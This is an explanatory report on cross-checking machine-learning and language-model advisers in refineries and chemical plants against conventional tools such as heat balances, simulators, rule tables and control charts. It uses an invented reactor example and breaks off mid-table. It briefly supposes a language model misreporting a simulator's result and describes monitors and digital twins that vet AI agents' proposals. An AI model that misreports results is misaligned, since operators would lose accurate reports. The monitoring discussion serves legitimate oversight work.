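# Checking AI advice against conventional advisory tools in industrial operations

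## What the cross-check is and where it sits in a plant

Refineries, chemical works and power stations have long used software that advises on how hot a furnace should run, why a pump is vibrating or when a filter will need replacing. More and more of this software now relies on machine learning. An AI adviser is a machine-learning system, either a numerical model or a language model, that recommends or predicts but leaves the action to a person. A conventional tool also gives advice, but bases it on physical equations, fixed rules or classical statistics. A cross-check compares the AI adviser's output with a conventional tool's before anyone acts on the AI adviser's advice.

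The cross-check is useful because the two tools reach their answers in different ways, so a mistake in one may not appear in the other. However, both usually start from the same process data, meaning the measurements from a plant's sensors and laboratory that its control and data systems store and pass on. The check's value therefore depends partly on where those measurements come from and how they are handled before they reach the tools.

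### From the sensor to the operator

The running example is an invented plant. A fired heater burns gas to heat the reactor feed as it flows through the heater's tubes. The reaction gives off heat, so the stream leaves the reactor hotter than it entered. One temperature sensor sits at the reactor inlet and another at the outlet.

The inlet reading goes first to a controller, which is part of a control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such loops in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers programmable equipment that monitors or runs physical processes. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a set point (the target value), and an actuator makes the correction. In the example, the actuator is the heater's fuel valve. The loops run continuously, with cycles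 lasting from milliseconds to minutes. In a refinery or chemical works, the controllers usually belong to a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends set points to many local controllers and collects data from them. Operators watch the readings and change the set points on the system's screens.

The reading passes from the control system to the historian, the database that stores the plant's time-stamped measurements. Historians also keep events and alarms, and smaller ones often feed a plant-level one, according to *Data Historian*, a reference page from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. The stored value can differ from what the sensor measured. Historians often compress runs of unchanging values, because a single temperature sampled every half second produces more than 63 million values a year, as the International Society of Automation (ISA) calculates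 on its blog. Engineers also commonly filter out noise before storage. A historian probably samples no faster than once a second, and analysts may not know which computer supplied the time stamp, according to *When real time data that isn't real*, an article in the trade magazine Control Global.

An AI adviser typically works downstream of all this. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, places AI that supports operators' decisions at the site-wide level of a plant, the same level as the historian. A conventional tool often reads the same database as the AI, so a faulty flow meter can mislead both. The AI's advice appears on a screen. If the operator accepts it and enters a new set point, the controller moves the fuel valve, the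 temperature changes, and the sensor's next reading follows the same path.

### Advice, control and shutdown

The temperature controller moves the fuel valve automatically. The AI adviser's recommendation has no effect until the operator changes the set point. A separate safety system can close the valve regardless of what the controller and the operator are doing.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses operating limits to draw these boundaries in its technical guidance on control systems. Process control keeps the plant within its normal limits. Alarms alert operators to departures from normal that need timely assessment or action. Protective trips act automatically when the plant passes set points tied to its safe limits. In the chemical, refining and nuclear industries, the trips usually belong to a safety instrumented system, which NIST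 describes as a combination of sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves, that brings the process to a safe state when the process crosses a threshold. Designers often keep this system independent of ordinary control so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device.

The cross-check is an advisory tool rather than a safety system, because it works only through the operator. Where a safety function depends on an operator's action, HSE typically assumes one failure in ten demands for a well-designed system, and says exceptional care may achieve one in a hundred at best. Those figures are for people responding to a hazard rather than comparing two forecasts, but they are reason enough not to treat a cross-check as a substitute for a trip. A cross-check is more like an ordinary alarm. HSE does not normally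 class alarms as safety related, but values them because they reduce how often the safety system has to act. A cross-check that stops a bad set point also reduces those demands, and does so slightly earlier than an alarm would.

The nine agencies are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### The AI adviser and the conventional tool

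Many AI advisers take in measurements and output a number, such as a set point or the days left before a pump fails. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a test of one such adviser, a data-driven controller, in "advisor mode". The controller reads the actual state of the process from a historical log, solves an optimisation problem and recommends an action. The log then advances one time step to what actually happened next, regardless of the recommendation. This lets engineers judge the advice on real plant conditions without touching the plant, but it doesn't show how the process would have responded if someone had followed the advice.

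Language models are newer to this work. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), the adviser is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. An alarm or a periodic check starts the process. Software converts the plant's raw measurements into the derived quantities an operator works from, and the model then returns a diagnosis from a fixed vocabulary and one action from a bounded set. In the study, accepted actions took effect after a modelled decision delay. The design counts as an AI adviser in this report's sense only where a person accepts the actions. It places a language model directly above basic control, although in December 2025 CISA and its partners still described language models as typical of business networks, with predictive models used nearer the equipment.

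Conventional tools range from heat and mass balances to rule-based fault diagnosis and control charts. Official definitions of AI include some of these tools. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), expert systems count as AI because they draw inferences from rules and facts that human experts encoded. A rule-based diagnostic program can therefore count as AI and still serve as the conventional tool in a cross-check. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, including linear regression. According to *What is an AI system*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, they also exclude traditional physics models, even where machine learning makes them faster. CISA and its partners use a wider definition that includes statistical modelling, ladder logic (the relay-style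 rules engineers use to program industrial controllers) and some safety instrumented systems, though their guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models.

For the cross-check, how a number was produced matters more than the tool's legal label, and hybrid designs make this harder to establish. *little m* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for process optimisation, surveys frameworks that use structured prompts, engineering tools and process simulators to help analyse a plant's flowsheet. It also covers "physics-informed" learning, which builds physical laws into a trained model. If a language model got its recommendation by running a simulator, checking it against the same simulator would show whether the model had misreported the result, but would mostly repeat the original calculation. A similar problem would arise if a conventional tool relied on a trained model, such as a heat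 balance that took its heat-loss figure from a neural network. Whoever sets up a cross-check therefore has to trace which parts of each tool come from equations and which from data.

### The reactor example

All the numbers here are invented. The feed enters the reactor at 350 °C and leaves at 385 °C. A high-temperature alarm sounds at an outlet temperature of 400 °C, and the safety system shuts the heater down at 415 °C. An AI adviser trained on two years of historian records recommends raising the inlet temperature to 356 °C to make more product. It forecasts an outlet temperature of 391 °C.

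The conventional tool is a heat balance model. In steady operation, whatever heat the reaction releases, less what escapes through the reactor walls, must go into warming the stream:

outlet temperature = inlet temperature + net heat released ÷ (mass flow × specific heat capacity)

The stream flows at 20 kilograms per second and has a specific heat capacity of 2.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so warming it by one degree takes 50 kilowatts. The reaction now releases a net 1,750 kilowatts, which warms the stream by 35 degrees. A hotter feed makes the reaction run faster. According to the model's rate equation, an inlet temperature of 356 °C would raise the net heat to 2,000 kilowatts. The stream would then warm by 40 degrees, giving an outlet temperature of 396 °C.

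The gap is the difference between the two tools' answers to the same question, here 5 degrees. Both forecasts are below the alarm, one by 9 degrees and the other by only 4. The gap gives the operator a reason to look further before changing the set point, but it does not show which forecast is wrong.

The heat balance model tests one consequence of the AI adviser's recommendation, and the comparison is possible only because the adviser also produced a figure for that consequence. The model did not recommend an inlet temperature itself, and it cannot show whether 356 °C is the best setting or whether the extra product is worth the fuel. The operator still has much to judge even when the figures match. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language-model advice in industry, points out that tests of fault classification or technical knowledge do not establish whether a recommendation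 is acceptable under the plant's conditions. That also depends on operating procedures, alarm rules, sensor quality and who has the authority to act.

### Safeguards that resemble a cross-check

Engineers could instead compare the AI adviser with a second AI, which may catch a programming error or an unlucky training run, but two models trained on the same historian records can have the same gaps. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* describes a version of this problem. Testing a controller in simulation requires an accurate model of the process, and in a purely data-driven project every available model derives from the same data. The heat balance adds conservation of energy, which does not come from the records, even if engineers fit some of the balance's coefficients to plant data.

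A hard limit on the adviser's output is simpler still, but it contains no second estimate. A hypothetical cap of 370 °C on recommended inlet temperatures would always let 356 °C through, whatever the feed flow or the state of the catalyst. Statistical process control, a classical method for spotting unusual values, has much the same limitation when applied to the AI's output. CISA and its partners give the example of applying it to the downtime predicted by an AI maintenance system. Although the method needs no machine learning, it differs from a conventional advisory tool because it works only on the AI's own output. It can flag a forecast unlike the earlier ones but will miss an error that they all share.

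In a cross-check, the operator sees the conventional tool's answer alongside the AI's while the AI is still running. A fallback takes over after the AI has failed or somebody has switched it off. The same heat balance model could serve as a cross-check in one plant and as a fallback in another. A plant may keep its old advisory software for emergencies and never compare its answers with the AI's.

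### What official sources recommend and report

The joint guidance of December 2025 carries more weight than most documents on the subject because nine security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed it. CISA and its partners want critical infrastructure operators to train their staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors, including human senses, vibration and temperature sensors, and voltage readings. Staff should also know what to do when the output is invalid. The agencies call for thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance drops too low, and for failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual operation.

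They do not describe a comparison between two advisers. A second thermometer can confirm that the reactor inlet is at 350 °C, but unlike a heat balance, it can't predict the outlet temperature once the inlet reaches 356 °C. It can, however, expose a faulty instrument that both advisers relied on, which comparing their forecasts may not do.

There is little evidence of what companies do in practice. In a study for HSE, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gathered 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors. An anonymous online survey, open from August to November 2024, supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff contributed others from their own knowledge and contacts. Respondents reported control measures that included "parallel safety systems", which the researchers describe as redundant, non-AI measures for backup protection. They list automatic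 shutdown and fallback procedures separately.

That hints that plants cross-check AI advice but falls well short of showing it. Chambers and colleagues neither count nor describe the parallel systems, so the phrase could equally mean a relief valve or a second calculation. The form for database entries also gave a parallel safety system as an example of a control measure, which may have influenced some of the answers. Few of the 247 uses look like advice on process settings. A quarter involved drafting health and safety documents, and under 4% involved predictive maintenance. The researchers classed expert systems as AI, so "non-AI" in their study is narrower than "conventional" is here. Some respondents did not know what kind of AI they were using, so they would find it hard to say whether a second tool differed from it.

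The method limits the findings further. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn, with some help from e-bulletins and stakeholder organisations. They had no time to pilot their seven questions, most of which invited free text. People chose whether to take part and described their own systems. The researchers argue that professionals from all the sectors HSE regulates are active on LinkedIn, but they accept that the results are not statistically representative.

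British law leaves the choice of method to the plant. HSE requires a risk assessment wherever the use of AI affects health and safety at work, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. A company could include a cross-check among those controls, but HSE's published approach does not call for one. HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI.

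## Which conventional tools can check which advice

AI advisers mostly recommend a setting, forecast a value, diagnose a fault or estimate when equipment will need maintenance. A conventional tool can check such advice only if it addresses the same question, or one that the advice depends on. A plant cannot use a heat balance to identify a failing bearing, for example, or a control chart to choose a furnace temperature. Some tools also take more work to keep accurate than others, and this often determines whether a plant has a usable one.

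### Simulation from physical laws

A process simulator applies conservation of mass and energy to each vessel and adds equations for what those laws don't determine, such as how fast a reaction runs. A steady-state model assumes the plant has settled and calculates the resulting conditions. A dynamic model calculates how the material and heat stored in the equipment change over small time steps, so it can also show how long a change takes and whether a temperature overshoots.

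Modelling even a small plant takes many equations. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests language-model agents that respond to faults in a simulation of a hypothetical acetone plant with one reactor and one distillation column. The dynamic model of the plant has 113 variables. Of these, 41 describe quantities that build up or drain away over time, and physical relations such as vapour pressure determine the other 72 at each instant.

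Simulators can check a setting by predicting its effects, and a forecast by producing another to compare it with. They need current flows, temperatures and compositions, the physical properties of the materials, and coefficients that engineers fit to the plant. According to Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, the fitting usually takes relatively few measurements and the models can stay accurate over a wide range of conditions if their assumptions hold, but maintaining a complex physical model is often uneconomic. Bikmukhametov and Jäschke (2022), in *Hybrid Machine Learning Modeling of Engineering Systems*, explain that models need continual maintenance because they gradually become less accurate as instruments drift, fluids change and equipment degrades.

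An out-of-date or oversimplified model can make good advice look wrong. Pannocchia's lecture slides, *Steady-state Real-Time Optimization*, give a reactor example in which the settings that an imperfect model rates as best earn a profit of 151.3, 22% less than the 193.2 earned at the true optimum. An AI adviser that had found the true optimum would have been right to disagree with that model.

A simulator can also miss a disturbance that is not in its inputs. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* used a forward simulation to check the language model's proposed actions, but the simulation had no information about the true disturbance. It passed some actions as safe that later contributed to a shutdown.

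Physical models can sometimes check maintenance advice too. *Pragmatism in industrial modelling, applied to "ladle lifetime in the steel industry"* (Johansen, Løvfall and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of wear in the brick lining of steel ladles, built so that operators at the Spanish company Sidenor could judge whether a ladle was fit for one more use. If the lining is too thin, 140 tons of liquid steel may escape. The model uses the amounts of steel, slag and additives, the heating power, the stirring gas and the vacuum pressure, and tracks the state of the bricks from one use to the next.

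The model also leaves out several causes of wear, including cracks from pouring hot steel into a cold ladle and radiation from the heating arcs. The developers realised only late in the project, from plant video, that vacuum treatment agitates the steel violently near the surface, and they had to recalculate the forces on the lining. If an AI adviser recommended an earlier repair than the model indicated, it might have picked up one of the missing effects. Neither tool replaces the visual inspection of the lining that Sidenor's staff carry out after every use.

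### The reactor's heat balance

The heat balance in the running example is about the smallest useful simulator. Its general form covers a reactor that is still changing:

change in stored heat = heat carried in by the feed − heat carried out by the product + heat released by the reaction − heat lost through the walls

Vyas and Mercangöz use an equation of this form, with additional terms for a heating jacket, vented gas and emergency cooling. Once the reactor reaches a steady state, its stored heat stays constant, and the heat from the reaction that isn't lost through the walls warms the stream.

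The reactor's numbers are still invented. The stream now takes up a net 1,750 kilowatts, so if the walls lose 100, the reaction must be releasing 1,850.

The balance also needs a figure for how much faster the reaction runs when the feed is hotter. Chemical engineers usually get it from the Arrhenius equation:

heat released at the new temperature = heat released now × exp[(E ÷ R) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

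T₁ and T₂ are the present and proposed inlet temperatures, 623 and 629 kelvin. R is the gas constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how sharply the reaction responds to temperature. With an activation energy of 69 kilojoules per mole, the heat released rises by a factor of 1.135, to 2,100 kilowatts. Subtracting the 100 kilowatts lost through the walls leaves 2,000 kilowatts, the figure on which the model's forecast of 396 °C is based.

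The activation energy is the least certain of these numbers, so an engineer would vary it. At 35 kilojoules per mole the forecast falls to 393.5 °C, and at 100 it rises to 398.5 °C. The AI adviser's 391 °C is below that range.

The operator can learn more by working backwards from the AI adviser's forecast outlet temperature of 391 °C. At that temperature the stream would warm by 35 degrees, as it does today, so the net heat released would not have risen. But the AI adviser recommended the change to make more product, and a reaction that gives off heat normally releases more when it makes more product. The forecast could still be right if the hotter feed suppresses a side reaction that also gives off heat, or if the walls lose 350 kilowatts instead of 100, though a loss that large would be hard to miss. The operator can ask the process engineer why the net heat would not rise.

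This version of the balance applies the inlet temperature to the whole reactor. But the stream heats up as it flows, which speeds up the reaction, while the falling reactant concentration slows it down. A fuller model divides the reactor into slices and repeats the balance for each one.

### Predictive control and optimisers in advisory mode

Model predictive control calculates settings itself, whereas the heat balance can only check a temperature that someone has suggested. It uses a model of the process to forecast the effects of possible sequences of adjustments, picks the sequence that best meets its targets within the plant's limits, makes the first adjustment and repeats the calculation. Commercial versions adjust set points minute by minute, according to Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*.

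A real-time optimiser may sit above these controllers and calculate the steady state at which the plant should run. It conventionally uses a rigorous steady-state model, the plant's constraints and an economic objective (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2022). In advisory mode, either tool displays its recommended settings and leaves any change to the operator, who can compare these settings directly with the AI adviser's.

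*Real-Time Optimization for a Multi-Reactor Polymerization Process* (Kaufmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser used at plants run by the plastics maker Borouge International. It runs a first-principles model above the existing predictive controllers, on a cycle of perhaps one to five minutes. The first site, a polypropylene plant, received the system in 2023. Engineers ran it in advisory mode for several weeks to validate it before letting it write set points directly. A polyethylene plant followed in 2025, and the company planned a third installation for 2026. At the polyethylene plant, the optimiser cut catalyst use without reducing output, though the company does not publish the size of the saving. Running the optimiser in advisory mode would also let engineers compare it with an AI adviser, but Kaufmann and colleagues do not report trying that.

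The optimiser stays accurate because it keeps adjusting its model to match the plant's measurements. For example, if predicted and measured production differ, it changes how fast the modelled catalyst loses activity. It applies its settings only when the plant is steady. During a disturbance or a change of product it only calculates them, so this kind of tool is least useful as a check at times when an operator may especially want a second opinion.

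Two optimisers can also recommend different settings because they have different objectives. The Borouge system can either meet a fixed production target at the lowest cost or produce as much as the equipment allows, and the best temperature for one objective may be wrong for the other. Engineers need to confirm that both tools have the same objective and limits before drawing conclusions from a difference between their recommended settings.

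Predictive controllers can also use machine learning, so not all of them are conventional tools. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review, finds machine learning in the process model, the estimation of the plant's state and the optimisation. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* ran a predictive controller in advisor mode, but that controller had learned its model from data and so counts as an AI adviser. It scored well on 16 production batches that were not used in its initial training, but the scores came from its own predictions of how those batches would have gone.

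Any model predictive controller depends on its prediction model. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) describes the traditional remedy for a model that has drifted, which is to identify it again from new plant data. If a plant has stopped doing this, its controller may still run acceptably because feedback corrects small errors, but the controller's forecasts are a poor standard for checking other forecasts.

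### Rules and written limits

A rule-based expert system compares the plant's condition with patterns people wrote down, such as "low flow, high motor current and a closed valve suggest a blocked line". A written operating limit is the simplest kind of rule. Both need accurate readings, and somebody has to revise them when equipment or procedures change. They can check whether a diagnosis is sound or a recommended setting is permissible.

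How well rules diagnose faults depends heavily on what they were written to do. Vyas and Mercangöz wrote a program that matches alarms, failed pumps, poorly performing controllers and unusual readings against a catalogue of faults. At the first confirmed sign of trouble, it ranked a true fault highest in 14 of 20 simulated scenarios. Two language models did so in 15 and 18 scenarios with the same evidence. The program and both models had a true fault among their top three guesses every time. An operator would therefore have done better to compare shortlists than first choices, especially as most of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms. The program also cannot name a fault that is missing from its catalogue.

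In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, the rule table, which reacted to alarm thresholds, identified the cause in only 2 of 15 simulated emergencies, while the language model identified the cause in all 15 at some point in each episode. Yet the table kept the plant within its safety limits as reliably as the model did. Rules like these could confirm that the AI's proposed action was reasonable but would be almost no help in checking whether its explanation was true.

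Vyas and Mercangöz also tested rules as a filter on proposed actions. The agent had to cite evidence from the plant's records, name the hazard it was addressing, and show that it had the authority to act and had followed the relevant procedure. With the smallest of four language models, the number of scenarios that ended in a plant stop fell from 13 to 7 out of 20. The filter made little difference with the other three, one of which did slightly worse, with 8 stops instead of 7. The small model may have improved as much from having to supply this information as from the checking, because supplying it could have steered the model towards a usable command. The filter does not predict what an action will do, so an action can satisfy every rule and still trip the plant.

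### Statistical process control

In statistical process control, engineers measure how much each reading varies during a period of normal operation and set limits that normal variation rarely crosses. Because many readings move together, plants often use principal component analysis, a classical method that reduces them to a few common patterns. The T² statistic then measures how far the plant has moved along those patterns, and the Q statistic measures how far the readings deviate from them.

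Vyas and Mercangöz set each limit at roughly the level that 99% of normal readings stay below, and required three breaches in a row before confirming a fault. Their monitor confirmed a biased pressure sensor after 1 minute, a loss of cooling after 1.5 minutes and a failed pump after 2 minutes. A valve that gradually began to stick took 8.5 minutes because its effects had to build up first. With the biased sensor, Q rose first because one reading no longer fitted the rest. T² responded strongly only after the controller had acted on the false pressure reading and changed the plant's actual operating conditions.

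In the previous section's example, engineers applied process control charts to the AI's own output. The charts can also test a diagnosis when applied to the plant's readings. If an AI adviser blames a pump but the most unusual readings all come from the condenser, the operator has a reason to hesitate. But a chart shows only which readings are unusual, so it may not distinguish a faulty pump from a faulty meter, since both can disturb the same readings.

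Charts are a poor way to test new settings. If the reactor's inlet has rarely been above 352 °C, then 356 °C will look abnormal whether or not it is a good setting. After every deliberate change to the process, engineers have to collect data from a new period of normal operation and recalculate the limits, or operators will learn to ignore the alarms.

### Hand calculation

An operator can do the backward step in the heat balance with four numbers and no simulator. The operator multiplies 50 kilowatts per degree by the 35-degree rise that the AI forecasts and gets 1,750 kilowatts, which matches today's figure. Hand calculations like this need hardly any upkeep, and the operator can see every assumption.

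Conventional tools can also test a short forecast or a diagnosis. Vyas and Mercangöz estimate how long the plant has before it reaches a limit by dividing the remaining distance by the current rate of change. An outlet temperature of 391 °C that is rising by half a degree a minute would reach the reactor's 400 °C alarm in 18 minutes. They treat the result as a rough short-range indicator because the rate can change at any moment. For a suspected leak, the operator can compare what flows into a tank with what flows out. If 10 kilograms a second flow in and 8 flow out but the level stays constant, either 2 kilograms a second are escaping or an instrument is wrong. Data reconciliation applies the same comparison systematically across a whole plant.

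An operator in a hurry might check the AI adviser's forecast by adding the 6-degree rise in feed temperature to the present outlet temperature of 385 °C. This gives 391 °C, the same as the forecast. But the match does not confirm the forecast. The two figures agree because the shortcut assumes that the reaction releases no extra heat, which is the point in dispute.

### Would a good enough checker replace the AI?

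If a conventional tool can tell whether the AI is right, a plant might as well use that tool instead. Adelard, the NCC Group consultancy, raises this objection in discussing automated monitoring in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. For this reason, Adelard considers it unlikely that a non-AI system could determine the correct output on all inputs.

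The argument assumes that plants use AI only for tasks that conventional software cannot do, that checking an answer means working out the correct answer, and that any tool that can work out the correct answer for every input can do the whole task itself. If all three assumptions hold, a plant with a good reason to use AI never has a conventional tool that can fully check the AI's answers.

The claim about why plants use AI is too strong. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that a data-driven model needs little physical knowledge and is quick to deploy and maintain, while a physical model takes a lot of work but may hold up better under new conditions. A plant might reasonably want the AI for daily advice and the physical model for unusual proposals. Still, some evidence supports the objection. In *Large reasoning models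 for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, the best language-model set-up kept a simulated plant within its limits in all 39 episodes, but so did a conventional controller designed for that plant. The AI's demonstrated advantage was in diagnosis. A company that already has such a controller should be able to say what else it wants the AI for.

The premise about checking is weaker. The heat balance can show that an inlet temperature of 356 °C brings the outlet too close to the alarm, which is enough to reject it, without finding the best inlet temperature. Adelard makes the same reply a few pages later. In some applications, the AI searches a vast space for candidate solutions and conventional systems can judge any given one, for instance by trying out a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin (a running simulation of the plant).

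The strength of this reply depends on how hard the search is. The search is trivial for a single inlet temperature, because an engineer could run the balance at every whole degree from 350 to 370 °C in 21 calculations. Ten set points with 20 possible values each would give about ten trillion combinations. That number alone doesn't make a strong case for AI, because conventional optimisers don't try every combination. Kaufmann and colleagues' optimiser searches for the best settings every few minutes. The objection therefore mostly succeeds where a plant has a good physical model and only continuous settings to choose, since adding an objective and a search routine lets the checking tool give advice too. It fails for the reactor's heat balance only because the balance is incomplete. The balance can rule out a temperature but can't choose one, because it doesn't include product prices, product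 quality or catalyst life.

The reply is stronger for fault response, which may involve starting pumps and changing several settings within minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz used a digital twin that exactly copied the simulated plant, including its active faults. The twin ran each of the agent's proposals 30 minutes ahead and compared the result with doing nothing. When GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, this check cut plant stops from 9 to 5 out of 20. In a second set of tests, where the agent made fewer decisions, the same model had 7 stops with or without the twin. The smallest model had 13 without it and 12 with it. Even a perfect forecast did little for an agent that seldom proposed anything useful, so a tool that can judge proposals cannot always replace one that makes them.

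These results come from a single run of each scenario, and the simulated clock stopped while the agent and the twin worked. The twin's decisions took about two minutes on average with GPT-5 nano and more than five with two of the other models, and a real plant would have kept changing during that time. The researchers also used their simulator to try single actions offline, and found that none would have rescued the plant in four cases of lost condenser cooling. This kind of search doesn't need a language model, and it may be enough for a plant when the actions are simple.

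Checking proposals one at a time can also miss failures that build up over several actions. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, 3 of 156 episodes across the four language-model set-ups ended in a shutdown. The model had not carried out a rejected action in any of the three, and two of the shutdowns built up through series of actions that were each acceptable on their own. Removing the checks changed no outcome for the best set-up, which suggests that a cross-check on a good adviser may go a long time without showing any benefit.

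Engineers can make advice easier to check by asking the adviser for supporting information as well as a recommendation. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, proposes a small, trusted monitor for self-driving cars. In designs of this kind, the main controller has to supply evidence that its next move is safe, and the monitor only has to check that evidence. The reactor's AI adviser did something similar when it forecast an outlet temperature along with its recommendation.

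The reply fails when the AI's task is to recognise something. Suppose an AI adviser reports, from vibration readings, that a pump bearing is beginning to fail. If the damage is a pit in the bearing's outer ring, an engineer can check the report conventionally, because the balls strike the pit at a rate set by the bearing's geometry and the shaft's speed. For an invented bearing with nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they travel around, on a shaft that turns 25 times a second, the rate is 9 ÷ 2 × 25 × (1 − 0.2), or 90 strikes a second, and the engineer can look for a peak at that frequency.

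But the AI may have detected a faint combination of changes that appears weeks before any such peak. No equation predicts that combination, so the absence of a peak is only weak evidence against the warning. A conventional program could confirm the warning only by recognising the same pattern, and a program that could do that would make the AI unnecessary. Images raise the same problem. Adelard notes that even deciding whether a picture's lighting suits an AI system may be infeasible to automate, and that some AI may be so complex that only other AI can monitor it effectively. To check advice like this, somebody has to take another kind of measurement or open the pump.

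### Hybrid models

Many industrial models are partly physical and partly learned. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives the example of a bioreactor model with fixed equations for the mass balances and a cell growth rate learned from data. Such a hybrid may look like a conventional tool on the operator's screen, but whether it can serve as one in a cross-check depends on which part produces the disputed number.

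In a serial hybrid, the learned part supplies inputs to the physical equations. *DNA* (2026), a paper on industrial digital twins, describes a gold-leaching model in which a neural network estimates the reaction rates and a physical model uses them. If the reactor's heat balance worked this way, it would still conserve energy, but its figure of 2,000 kilowatts would come from a network trained on much the same records as the AI adviser. The whole 5-degree gap depends on that figure, so the operator would be comparing two learned estimates. Switching the network off would not help, because the balance would then have no reaction rate.

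The physical and learned parts of a parallel hybrid are easier to separate, because it adds a learned correction to a complete physical forecast. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) explains that this correction is useful because ageing equipment and effects missing from the equations make physical predictions systematically wrong. Suppose a network trained on the heat balance's past errors lowered the heat balance's forecast from 396 °C to 391.5 °C. The operator would see almost exactly the AI adviser's figure and might never learn what the physical equations had predicted. The display should therefore show the uncorrected forecast as well.

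The correction may still be right, and engineers should take it seriously if the balance has read 4.5 degrees too high for months under similar conditions. But according to Lawrence and colleagues, the corrected forecast may be no better than the physical one when conditions differ drastically from those in training, which is when a plant most needs the check. A correction can also hide the need to retune the physical model. For a related reason, the drying paper limits the learned part of its model so that it cannot absorb slow errors that should be corrected in the physical equations.

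Some hybrid models estimate their own uncertainty. Bikmukhametov and Jäschke use a neural network to set the friction coefficient in a physical model of oil, gas and water flowing through a pipe. The network produces a range of plausible coefficients, which the physical model turns into a range of pressures. A wide range is a sign that the model may need recalibration. The method assumes that the physical equations have the right structure, so it does not detect errors in that structure.

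It is hard to say how much fitting to data turns a physical model into AI. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) counts calibrating a physical model's parameters as a form of hybrid modelling. By that standard, Borouge's optimiser is a hybrid, and so is any heat balance with a fitted activation energy. Adelard counts even linear regression as AI. Under these definitions, a working plant would have hardly any conventional tools.

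For a cross-check, engineers can distinguish a fixed equation with a few fitted coefficients from a flexible function that can fit almost any pattern in the data. New data can change the activation energy in the Arrhenius equation, but cannot make the equation predict a slower reaction at a higher temperature. A neural network can predict this unless someone builds in a restriction. Samadi and Schuppert propose a formal version of this separation that treats physical laws as fixed constraints and the learned part as a set of beliefs whose spread engineers can measure. They tested it on a classification problem with noisy labels, so its value in a plant is still unknown. They also describe rules that restrict the learned part when inputs fall outside the range of its training data, which would matter here if the reactor had rarely run at 356 °C.

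A language model can also make a purely physics-based tool less independent by operating it. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026), an agent reads data from a commercial simulator, changes its variables and reports the results in plain language. The simulator's equations are conventional, but the agent chooses their inputs. If such an agent entered the reactor's feed flow as 25 kilograms a second instead of 20 and left the heat released at 2,000 kilowatts, the balance would forecast an outlet temperature of 388 °C. The arithmetic would be correct, so an operator could catch the mistake only by checking the inputs.

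## How the two outputs are compared

Suppose engineers add a search routine to the invented reactor's heat balance so that it, like the AI adviser, can recommend an inlet temperature. The AI adviser recommends 356 °C and the heat balance recommends 353 °C. The operator can't tell from the 3-degree difference alone whether it matters.

### Why the difference between settings says little

As the Borouge example showed, tools with different objectives can recommend different settings. The order of a language model's instructions can also change its priorities. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), language-model agents used an optimiser to study how a power grid would cope with line failures. They put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt listed cost first. A power engineer would put feasibility first, since a case with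 no feasible solution often means a possible blackout.

Quite different settings can also be almost equally good. Profit changes little near its peak, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best setting. In a made-up example, if a setting one degree off costs £1 an hour, one three degrees off costs about £9 an hour, which is trivial for a plant that earns thousands. Near an operating limit, however, the same three-degree difference could set off an alarm.

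When a plant has several settings to choose, different combinations can work almost equally well. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical. Many combinations of the fresh acetic acid feed and the fraction of liquid recycled earned nearly the same profit, so they had to set the recycled fraction at a fixed value. Two tools could have recommended very different fractions and both been right.

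### Running both recommendations through both models

To compare the two recommendations by their consequences, engineers first give both tools the same objective, limits and plant data. Each tool then makes its recommendation, and each tool's model forecasts what would happen under both. The operator can compare the four forecasts for temperature, output and distance from the limits.

In the reactor example, both tools use the same invented rule to choose the highest whole-degree inlet temperature that keeps the forecast outlet at least 9 degrees below the 400 °C alarm. The reactor now makes 30 tonnes an hour, and the heat balance assumes output rises in proportion to the heat released.

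| Recommended inlet temperature | Forecast by the AI adviser | Forecast by the heat balance |
|---|---|---|
| 356 °C (from the AI adviser) | Outlet 391 °C, 9 degrees below the alarm; 32.0 tonnes an hour | Outlet 396 °C, 4 degrees below the alarm; 34.1 tonnes an hour |
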